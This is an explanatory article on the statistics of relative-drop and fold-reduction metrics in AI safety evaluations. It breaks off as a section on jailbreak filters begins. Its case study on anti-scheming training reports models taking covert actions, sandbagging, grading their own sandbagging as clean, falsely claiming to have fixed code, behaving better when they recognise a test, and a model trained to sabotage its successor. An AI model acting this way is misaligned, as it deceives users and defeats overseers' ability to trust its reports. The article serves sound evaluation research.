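# Relative-drop and ratio metrics in AI safety evaluation, and their statistical pitfalls

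## What a relative drop is, and how uncertainty is attached to it

A relative drop is the share of an unwanted behaviour that disappears after a change, such as retraining an AI model, adding a filter or replacing one version with the next. If the behaviour then occurs a quarter as often as before, the relative drop is 75 per cent. In AI safety, the behaviour may be agreeing to help with a crime, lying to the user or replying poorly to someone in distress. Researchers measure how often it occurs with tests called safety evaluations, which they run mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often report the result as a relative figure, such as "75 per cent fewer bad answers" or "a fourfold reduction".

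Each of these figures is calculated from a ratio of two measured rates. Both rates come from a limited number of tests, so both carry error, and when the counts are small the error in the ratio can be very large. The same 75 per cent can therefore rest on strong evidence or on almost none. Statisticians developed most of the tools for telling these cases apart decades ago, largely for medicine, but AI researchers use them unevenly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16 per cent of more than 400 papers on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) reported any statistics.

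### From prompts to a rate

In an evaluation, testers send the model a set of messages, called prompts. A grader, either a person or a second model, labels each of the model's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The rate is the fraction of answers labeled unacceptable.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. A grader model classified each answer as a refusal, partial help with caveats, or full compliance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 83.1 per cent of answers were refusals, 10.9 per cent were partial help and 5.9 per cent were full compliance. The unwanted rate is therefore 5.9 per cent if only full compliance counts as a failure, and 16.8 per cent if partial help counts too. Any ratio computed from this rate depends on which definition is used. If a safety measure turned every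 fully compliant answer into partial help and changed nothing else, the unwanted rate would fall by 100 per cent under the narrow definition and not at all under the broad one.

### One change, four figures

Take a simple case. A developer sends 200 harmful prompts to a model, and the grader marks 40 of the answers unacceptable. After a round of safety training the developer sends 200 fresh prompts of the same kind, and this time the grader marks 10. The baseline rate, before the safety measure, is 40/200, or 20 per cent. The new rate is 10/200, or 5 per cent. Four figures describe the change:

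- The rate ratio is the new rate divided by the baseline rate: 5/20 = 0.25.
- The relative drop is one minus the rate ratio: 75 per cent.
- The fold reduction is the baseline rate divided by the new rate: 20/5, a 4-fold reduction.
- The absolute drop is the baseline rate minus the new rate: 15 percentage points.

The baseline can come from an earlier version of the same model, a rival model, or an untreated group. The general term for its source is the comparator.

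The rate ratio and the relative drop come from medicine, where they are called the relative risk (or risk ratio) and the relative risk reduction. In one trial of the anticoagulant apixaban, 8.8 per cent of patients on placebo developed a blood clot, against 1.7 per cent of those on the drug. The relative risk was 0.19, so the relative risk reduction was 81 per cent. Vaccine efficacy is also a relative risk reduction. A vaccine with 90 per cent efficacy leaves the vaccinated group with a tenth of the disease rate of the unvaccinated group, whether the unvaccinated rate is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Doctors have long argued over whether such figures should appear without the absolute ones. Even in medicine, which has used these measures for longer, reporting is often unclear. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials*, a review of 308 trials, found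 95 that gave an unadjusted relative risk, and 65 of those did not make clear how the investigators had computed the interval around it.

The relative drop and the fold reduction are both asymmetric, but in different ways. The table keeps the baseline at 40 unacceptable answers out of 200 and varies only the number after the change.

| Unacceptable answers after the change (of 200) | Rate ratio | Relative drop | Fold reduction | Absolute drop, in points |
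|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | −100% | 0.5 | −20 |
| 40 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 75% | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 40 | 19.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | no finite value | 20 |

A relative drop can never exceed 100 per cent, since a rate cannot fall below zero, but its lower limit depends on the baseline. The worst possible result is −400 per cent from a baseline of 20 per cent and −9,900 per cent from a baseline of 1 per cent. With the fold reduction, all increases in the rate fall between 0 and 1, while improvements have no upper limit as the new rate nears zero. The rows for 2 and 1 differ in the label of a single answer out of 200. Between them, the absolute drop rises by half a percentage point and the relative drop by two and a half, but the fold reduction jumps from 20 to 40. A reported 40-fold reduction therefore depends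 heavily on whether the grader flagged one answer or two.

### The range around a single rate

A rate of 5 per cent from 200 answers is an estimate, and another 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different one. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of many repeated studies. The simplest method, usually named after the statistician Abraham Wald, extends the range 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate p. The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and for a rate from n independent answers it is √(p(1−p)/n). For 40 of 200 answers, the interval is 20 per cent plus or minus 5.5 percentage points.

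The rule is unreliable when the rate is near zero, which is where safety evaluators usually hope it will be. If none of 200 answers is unacceptable, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that an unacceptable answer cannot occur. If one, two or three are unacceptable, the lower end of the interval falls below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

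Edwin Wilson published a better rule in 1927. The simple rule computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is unreliable exactly when the count is small. Wilson's rule works through the candidate true rates instead, and for each one computes the standard error that this candidate would produce. It keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed rate. Take 1 unacceptable answer in 200, an observed rate of 0.5 per cent. A true rate of 2.5 per cent has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the observed rate lies 1.8 standard errors away and the candidate stays. A true rate of 3 per cent lies just over two standard errors away and drops out. Solving for the two edges gives the formula, with z = 1.96:

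( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Wilson interval is 15.0 to 26.1 per cent for 40 of 200, and 2.7 to 9.0 per cent for 10 of 200. For 1 of 200 it is 0.1 to 2.8 per cent, whereas the simple rule gives −0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Papers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple rule because the central limit theorem (averages of many independent values follow a bell curve) applies to any evaluation with enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, replied with simulations. They drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated artificial evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions the simple 95 per cent intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions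 they did worse. Wilson's intervals performed well at every size. Arawjo's simulations also favour Wilson's intervals for yes-or-no outcomes.

The shortfall of two and a half points at 100 questions may understate the problem for safety evaluations, because those simulations spread the true rates over the whole range, whereas a safety evaluation may have a true rate of 1 per cent or less. At rates that low, the number of questions is a poor guide to whether the bell curve applies. For this purpose, an evaluation with a thousand prompts and two unacceptable answers is very small.

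### The range around a ratio

Dividing the endpoints of two rates' separate intervals gives too wide an interval for their ratio. The lowest plausible new rate is divided by the highest plausible baseline rate, and the highest new rate by the lowest baseline rate, which assumes that both estimates are off by their full margins in opposite directions at once. For a fall from 40 of 200 to 10 of 200, this gives a relative drop of anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent.

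The standard method uses the logarithm of the ratio. Logarithms turn division into subtraction and remove the lopsidedness, so a halving and a doubling are equally far from "no change", at −0.69 and +0.69. The errors of a log ratio also follow a bell curve more closely than those of the ratio itself. In the notation used here, the baseline count is x₁ of n₁ and the new count is x₂ of n₂. *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* (Efird, 2025) sets out the derivation for medical trials in three steps.

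First, an observed rate p = x/n has a squared standard error of p(1−p)/n. Second, a small change in p changes the logarithm of p by 1/p times as much, so the squared standard error of the logarithm is about 1/p² times p(1−p)/n. That simplifies to (1−p)/(pn), and since pn is just the count x, it equals 1/x − 1/n. Third, the log ratio is the difference between two such logarithms, and when the two samples are independent their squared standard errors add up:

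squared standard error of the log ratio = 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂

For the fall from 40 of 200 to 10 of 200, the sum is 1/40 − 1/200 + 1/10 − 1/200 = 0.115, and its square root, the standard error of the log rate ratio, is 0.339. The rate ratio is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.386. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −2.051 and −0.722, which correspond to rate ratios of 0.129 and 0.486. The relative drop is therefore 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 51 to 87 per cent. Expressed as a fold reduction, the same result is 4, with an interval from 2.1 to 7.8. The interval for the relative drop extends further below the estimate than above it, while the interval for the fold reduction extends further above.

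If both counts were about a tenth as large, with 4 unacceptable answers out of 200 before safety training and 1 out of 200 after, the rate ratio would still be 0.25 and the relative drop 75 per cent. But the squared standard error of the log rate ratio would be 1/4 − 1/200 + 1/1 − 1/200 = 1.24, and the 95 per cent interval for the rate ratio would run from 0.028 to 2.22. That interval includes both a 97 per cent reduction in unacceptable answers and a more than twofold increase. A developer who reported "75 per cent fewer" from these counts would have calculated the drop correctly but learned very little about the effect of the training.

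The interval is wide mainly because one of the counts is a single unacceptable answer. That count contributes 1 of the 1.24 through the term 1/x₂, while the terms in n contribute almost nothing. Had the developer found the same 4 and 1 unacceptable answers among 20,000 prompts on each side, the interval would still have run from a 97 per cent drop to a rate 2.2 times as high. The precision of a ratio depends on the number of unwanted events, and extra prompts help only to the extent that they produce more of them. This is a problem for safety work because better models produce fewer events to count.

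Even with dozens of events in each group, the interval around a modest relative drop can be wide. In an illustrative trial from Efird, 50 of 500 patients on ordinary salt and 42 of 500 on a potassium substitute had a major cardiovascular event. The relative drop is 16 per cent, with an interval from a drop of 43 per cent to a rise of 24 per cent.

The interval for the absolute drop is simpler to calculate, because the squared standard errors of the two rates add without any logarithm. The drop is 15 points plus or minus 6.3 in the first case and 1.5 points plus or minus 2.2 in the second. The second interval again includes no change. But because unacceptable answers are rare on both versions of the model, it excludes a large absolute change in either direction, which the ratio does not show.

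The log-scale interval is an approximation. Efird warns that it assumes large samples and rates not too close to 0 or 1, and that the literature has little consistent advice on how large the samples must be. With a count of one, the limits of 0.028 and 2.22 are best treated as rough. The method fails when a count is zero, because 1/x is undefined, so evaluators then need exact methods. The formula also assumes separate prompts for the two versions. If both versions answer the same prompts, evaluators need a paired analysis.

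### The bootstrap

A second route to an interval needs no formula. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979, and it replaces algebra with repeated drawing from the data already in hand. For the relative drop from 40 to 10 of 200 it goes as follows:

1. List the 200 baseline labels (40 unacceptable, 160 acceptable) and, separately, the 200 new labels (10 and 190).
2. Draw 200 labels at random from the baseline list, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all. Do the same with the new list.
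3. Compute the relative drop from the two drawn sets.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, commonly 1,000 or 10,000.
5. Sort the results and read off the values with 2.5 per cent of the results below and 2.5 per cent above. These are the ends of the 95 per cent interval.

Medical statisticians use the method for this kind of figure. *Distribution of postpartum blood loss*, a reanalysis of four trials on bleeding after childbirth, drew 1,000 such samples per treatment and computed a relative risk from each matched pair.

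The method is attractive because the same five steps work for a ratio, a ratio of ratios or a figure for which nobody has derived a standard error. But they add no information about events beyond what the data contain. In the example of the fall from 4 to 1 of 200, the new list has a single unacceptable label, and a draw of 200 from it misses that label with probability (199/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The new rate is therefore zero in more than a third of the repetitions, which puts the upper end of the interval at a relative drop of 100 per cent. In nearly 2 per cent of the repetitions the baseline rate is zero, whether or not the new rate is, and the ratio has no finite value. Software may drop these cases without warning.

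Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, bootstrap intervals for a single rate contained the true value too rarely, much as the simple rule's intervals did. Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. Those tests covered averages and differences between averages, not ratios, but there is no reason to expect ratios of small counts to behave better. The log-scale formula is the natural first choice for comparing two independent rates, and the bootstrap is worth using when the data have a structure that the formula doesn't account for.

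### Which noise the interval covers

Another 200 prompts would have given a different rate for two reasons. A different selection might have contained more of the requests that the model handles badly. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with the same prompt on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of chance data noise and the second prediction noise.

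Miller gives the arithmetic. If the testers put each of n prompts to the model K times and average the answers, the squared standard error of the rate is

( variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K ) / n

Rerunning the same prompts shrinks only the second term, whereas adding prompts shrinks both. Two hypothetical models with a true failure rate of 20 per cent illustrate the extremes. The first always fails on a fifth of all prompts and never on the rest, while the second has a 20 per cent chance of failing on each prompt. A single run of 200 prompts cannot distinguish them, and the standard error is 2.8 points for both. Ten runs of those prompts would leave the first model's standard error at 2.8 points, because the same prompts would fail each time. For the second model, ten runs would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, as much as using 2,000 different prompts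 would.

Real models fall in between. Larsen ran each prompt five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. At temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts still changed label at least once, depending on the model. At temperature one, 13 to 24 per cent did. Some of these changes came from an inconsistent grader, not from the model. Most prompts got the same label every time, which suggests that reruns alone would leave much of the uncertainty in place. But prompts that produced more compliance were also less stable, so the unwanted answers that a relative drop counts came disproportionately from prompts where a rerun could change the result. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

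The sources of randomness that an interval should account for depend on the claim being made. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all questions like them. An interval for the first only has to account for the model's randomness, while an interval for the second must also account for the choice of questions and so has to be wider. A statement that safety training "reduced harmful answers by 75 per cent" is nearly always a claim of the second kind, because it is meant to apply beyond the 200 prompts tested.

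The distinction also governs what counts as one observation. Suppose the 200 prompts of the running example were 40 requests in five rewordings each, and the model treated all five rewordings of a request alike. The evidence would then be 8 of 40 before and 2 of 40 after. The squared standard error would rise fivefold, to 0.575. The interval for the relative drop, previously 51 to 87 per cent, would now run from a 94 per cent drop to an 11 per cent rise. The estimated drop would be unchanged, but the interval would no longer rule out that the training did nothing. The bootstrap handles this well if the analyst draws whole groups of related answers in the second step instead of single answers. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs (2026)*, a study of how models play strategic games, computed intervals for four models both with Wilson's method and by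 drawing whole groups. The intervals from whole groups were wider by a median factor of 4.1, because repeated trials shared a prompt and a game history.

The grader is a further source of error, and adding prompts or reruns will not average it away. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three grader models rate 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the overall score. Grader error may be larger on tests in which an attacker tries to trick the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared grader models with human labels on 6,442 answers and found them on average only slightly better than chance.

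A grader's false positives can distort a relative drop much more than an absolute one. If a grader catches every unacceptable answer but also marks 3 per cent of acceptable ones as unacceptable, a true fall in the rate of unacceptable answers from 20 to 5 per cent would appear as a fall from 22.4 to 7.9 per cent. The relative drop would then be 65 per cent instead of 75. A true fall from 2 to 0.5 per cent would appear as a fall from 4.9 to 3.5 per cent, a relative drop of only 29 per cent. The absolute drop would barely change, from 15 to 14.6 points in the first case and from 1.5 to just under 1.5 in the second. Sending more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong ratio.

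## The 30-fold drop in covert behaviour after anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, announced that a new kind of training had cut covert behaviour in two OpenAI reasoning models by a factor of about 30. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. These reductions are large, but the new rates are so close to zero that a change of a few tenths of a percentage point would greatly alter the fold reduction.

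### The training and the tests

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to share the developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe a hidden agenda directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train both models to read a set of written rules and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert a human when it cannot comply. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training tasks covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules.

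The test set was much broader, with 26 evaluations comprising more than 180 environments (simulated situations with a task and tools). Researchers built the evaluations separately so that they would differ from the training tasks. The evaluations covered sabotage, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). In one, testers told o3 that discovery of its sandbagging would stop its deployment, then had it grade a transcript of that sandbagging. In rare cases, it knowingly graded the transcript as clean.

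Because the tests differed so much from the training, the drop is good evidence that the training's effect spread beyond the behaviour it targeted. It is weaker evidence that the model schemes less. Both organisations point out that training could remove scheming or teach a model to hide it better, and that both outcomes would produce the same observable behaviour. A narrower confidence interval would not help distinguish them.

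### What rounding alone does

For o3, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent, which is an absolute drop of 12.6 percentage points, a relative drop of 96.9 per cent and a 32.5-fold reduction. The published rates are rounded, so the first could be anything from 12.95 to 13.05 per cent and the second anything from 0.35 to 0.45. The fold reduction could therefore be as low as 29 or as high as 37. For o4-mini, the range is 25 to 35. Rounding hardly affects the other two measures. For o3, the relative drop stays between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent and the absolute drop between 12.5 and 12.7 points.

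The fold reduction is sensitive to small changes in the low rate after training. In a follow-up experiment, Apollo and OpenAI gave the retrained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, and its covert action rate rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. Apollo calls this a slight degradation, which is fair for a rise of half a percentage point. But the rate nearly tripled, and the reduction from the original 8.7 per cent fell from 29-fold to 11-fold. The rise could also be partly due to chance. If the two rates came from 3 and 8 covert actions in 1,000 samples each, the 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a 30 per cent fall to a tenfold rise.

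### How many covert actions lie behind the ratio

The two organisations' announcements give percentages but not the number of runs, the rule for averaging across the 26 evaluations, or any confidence intervals. The table shows why the number of runs matters. Its counts are hypothetical, chosen to match o3's published rates as closely as whole numbers allow, and its intervals use the log-scale formula for independent samples.

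| Samples per version (hypothetical) | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Fold reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 39 | 1 | 39 | 5 to 280 |
| 3,000 | 390 | 12 | 32.5 | 18 to 58 |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 40 | 32.5 | 24 to 44 |

Even 300 samples per version would be enough to show that the training had a substantial effect, since the interval excludes any reduction smaller than fivefold. But they would be too few to distinguish a 30-fold reduction from a 10-fold or 100-fold one, which would matter when comparing this method with another.

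The intervals in the table are also too narrow if the samples are not independent. With just over 180 environments, 10,000 samples would mean about 55 runs of each, and a model that acts covertly once in a given environment is likely to do so again there. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the squared standard error:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

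Here m is the number of samples per cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which ranges from 0 when results within a cluster are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 6.5, and the interval for 10,000 samples would widen from 24–44-fold to roughly 15–72-fold.

The averaging rule can matter even more. In a hypothetical set of 26 evaluations, 25 have 400 samples each and one has 50. The baseline rate is 13 per cent in all of them, and after training the only covert actions are five in the small evaluation. Giving each evaluation equal weight produces a new rate of 0.38 per cent, a 34-fold reduction. Pooling all 10,050 samples produces a rate of 0.05 per cent, a 261-fold reduction. Both rules are valid, but equal weighting suits a question about the average kind of test, while pooling gives the largest evaluations the most weight.

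Readers also need to know what the testers counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. According to the card, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one observation gives a rate of 1.2 per cent, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant because users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

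### A smaller reduction in ordinary conversations

OpenAI also measured the training's effect on Chat Deception, an internal evaluation made up of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use. In a typical failure, the model claims to have fixed a user's code when it has not. Deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, which is a relative drop of 55 per cent, or a 2.2-fold reduction, far short of 30-fold. The absolute drop of 17.2 points, however, is larger than the 12.6 points for o3 on the scheming tests. The training therefore seems much less effective in ordinary conversations than on the scheming tests if judged only by fold reduction, but more effective if judged only by percentage points.

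OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable, because Chat Deception uses a different measurement method, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. False alarms by the grader, which make any relative drop look smaller, could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. For the true reduction to be 30-fold, the grader would have to wrongly flag about 13.6 per cent of honest answers, and nearly all the deception it found after training would have to be false alarms.

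More likely, the training works less well on everyday deception than on the behaviour in the scheming tests, or the models behaved better in those tests partly because they recognised them as tests. After the training, the model was still deceptive in 14.2 per cent of these conversations, which probably matters more to a user than either ratio.

### Awareness of the test as a confounder

Test awareness is a possible confounder, meaning something that changes along with the treatment and affects the outcome by a separate route. After the anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini.

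The researchers also edited o3's chain of reasoning, adding or removing statements that the situation was a test, and let the model continue. Covert actions became rarer when they added such statements and more common when they removed them. Because the researchers controlled the edits, this is evidence that test awareness causes the model to act covertly less often. Apollo Research concludes that test awareness could partly explain the drop in covert actions after anti-scheming training.

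The 2.2-point rise in the share of test-aware samples is small compared with o3's 12.6-point fall in covert behaviour, but it is more than five times the remaining covert rate of 0.4 per cent. Suppose that, without the extra awareness, the model would have acted covertly in 13 per cent of the additional test-aware samples, the same rate as the original o3. Its new rate would then have been about 0.7 per cent, and the reduction 19-fold instead of 32.5-fold. In the worst case, it would have acted covertly in all of those samples, giving a new rate of 2.6 per cent and a fivefold reduction. For o4-mini, the same two assumptions give reductions of 12-fold and 1.8-fold.

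The absolute drop is more robust than the relative drop, at least for o3. In the worst case, 10.4 of the 12.6 percentage points would remain for o3, but only 3.8 of 8.4 for o4-mini.

These calculations assume that awareness rose only as much as the net rise in stated awareness. This probably makes the training look better than it is, because a model may notice signs of a test without mentioning them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore separately measures how often a model raises the possibility of a test unprompted and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. The anti-scheming figures cover only unprompted mentions.

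In Apollo Research's later *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples. Although samples with more awareness had fewer covert actions when all environments were pooled, Apollo found no consistent link within individual environments, so the overall pattern came from differences between them. This weakens the case that awareness made GPT-5 behave better, but it does not overturn the o3 result, which came from changing the reasoning directly.

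Stated awareness, the confounder, has grown since 2025, and safety training is not the only cause. In an experimental OpenAI run that trained only for capabilities, it rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. Forkast, a news outlet, reports that Apollo found it in 43 per cent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 per cent from the later GPT-5.6 Sol. At such levels the worst-case calculation no longer sets a useful limit, because a 20-point rise in awareness could in principle account for all of a 12-point fall in covert actions.

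Apart from awareness, the developers' main caveat is that some serious failures survived the training. In a few cases the retrained models acted covertly without considering the rules, and in very rare cases they invented new principles. The researchers also gave a version of o4-mini the hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. This suppressed most of the sabotage, but further probing still found some. Apollo judges that the method, as studied, will not be sufficient for future models.

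### When the count reaches zero

At a true rate of 0.4 per cent, a batch of 50 samples has an 82 per cent chance of containing no covert action, so results broken down by evaluation should contain many zeros. When the count is zero, the fold reduction has no finite value and the log-scale formula fails.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a comparison group has no cases of a disease. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists the usual remedies, including reporting only the absolute difference, using Bayesian methods, and applying a continuity correction, which adds a small constant to the counts. The corrected ratio depends largely on the constant chosen. With 39 covert actions in 300 samples before training and none in 300 after, adding 0.5 to both counts gives a 79-fold reduction, while adding 0.1 gives a 391-fold reduction.

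**The rule of three.** A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be, given that the test found nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and p ≈ 3/n

The last step holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. With no covert actions in 300 samples, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent, which would be a 13-fold reduction from a baseline of exactly 13 per cent.

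The baseline is also an estimate, though, and combining two cautious limits makes the result more cautious than intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this objection to using the rule to compare treatments.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval applies the same reasoning to any count, using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count at a given true rate. The lower limit is the true rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The upper limit is the true rate at which a count at least as low would have that probability. For 1 of 300, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.84 per cent. For 0 of 300, the upper limit is 1.22 per cent, a little above the rule-of-three limit because it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on that side instead of 5. The method guarantees at least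 95 per cent coverage, but its intervals are often wider than necessary.

The Clopper-Pearson method can also give an interval for the ratio. If both versions faced the same number of samples and the retrained version's rate is r times the original's, the retrained version should account for about r/(1 + r) of all covert actions. With 39 covert actions before retraining and none after, the upper limit for that share is 9.0 per cent, which corresponds to a rate ratio of 0.099. The reduction is therefore at least about 10-fold, with no upper limit. With 39 before and 1 after, the interval runs from about 7-fold to 1,600-fold, whereas the log-scale formula gave 5 to 280. The method assumes rare events and is slightly too cautious at a baseline of 13 per cent. Still, the two lower limits are close, while the upper limits differ so widely that neither is worth quoting.

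**Bayesian intervals.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events and *b* non-events. After *x* events in *n* samples, it becomes Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible, the 95 per cent upper limit after no events is about 3/(*n* + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

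The agreement disappears with other priors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, considered a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The uniform prior gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent. But the old agent had caused reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. With the same data, a prior centred on that figure, with a 95 per cent chance that the rate was below 0.75 per cent, gives an upper limit of 0.11 per cent, lower by a factor of 16. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts with zero counts should use what they already know to choose the prior carefully, and should report the whole resulting distribution.

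Fold reductions are even more sensitive to the prior. For 39 of 300 before and 0 of 300 after, uniform priors on both rates give a 95 per cent interval of about 10-fold to 1,600-fold. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice that assumes little, gives about 15-fold to 80,000-fold. The lower limits are informative, but the upper limits come almost entirely from the prior because the data cannot rule out a true rate of practically zero after training.

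Bootstrap resampling fails completely here. If all 300 labels are "no covert action", every resample is identical, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals on real results from a 15-question mathematics competition, where a model's answers could easily be all right or all wrong. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the data before resampling. For 0 of 300 this gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent, in line with the rule of three. The repaired intervals reached about 95 per cent coverage or more in Anglin's simulations, but the most extreme true rate tested was 95 per cent, equivalent to an unwanted rate of 5 per cent, which is still far from 0.4 per cent.

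### How well these methods do in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models and tests with clustered questions. When the two models answered separate questions, standard intervals for the difference between their rates contained the true difference far too rarely in small samples. For the odds ratio, which is related to the rate ratio, they used Fisher's exact test, and its intervals were too wide. Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters came close to its stated coverage.

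The simulation favoured the Bayesian methods because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones. This is reassuring for small evaluations in general, but it does not settle which prior to use for a safety test with no failures. Winkler's example shows that the choice of prior can then affect the result more than the data do.

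### What a clean result can distinguish

An upper limit describes which rates remain possible. Kaur instead asks how much a clean result should change one's mind between two particular rates. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result under one rate by its probability under the other.

Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing none is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 per cent. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent, the chance is 77 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely would, after seeing no harmful answers, give the higher one a probability of 44 per cent instead of 50. The result barely helps to tell whether a safety measure halved the rate, though it still gives a useful upper limit of 0.57 per cent.

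A clean result, with no harmful answers, is much stronger evidence when the rates being compared are higher. An evaluator needs 458 prompts without a harmful answer to make a rate of 1 per cent ten times less likely relative to 0.5 per cent, but about 4,600 to do the same for 0.1 per cent relative to 0.05 per cent. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. With 520 prompts, a clean result makes a rate of 1 per cent about 14 times less likely relative to 0.5 per cent. Even a single harmful answer would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a true rate of 1 per cent would produce about five.

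Comparing two versions of a model takes more data than checking one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent takes about 9,200. If a successor to the anti-scheming training halved o3's remaining covert actions in this way, the headline figure would rise from about 30-fold to 65-fold, but researchers who tested fewer than 9,200 prompts per version could easily miss the improvement.

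## Testing a jailbreak filter before and after on the same prompts

Those sample sizes apply when each version is tested on different prompts. If both versions are tested on the same prompts, an evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt, which often takes far less data. Anthropic tested filters against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It ran the same attacks with and without the filters, but didn't account for this pairing when calculating its published error bars. The omission hardly affects the main result, a fall in successful attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but it may have reversed the conclusion about how often the filters block harmless requests.

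### The filters and their results

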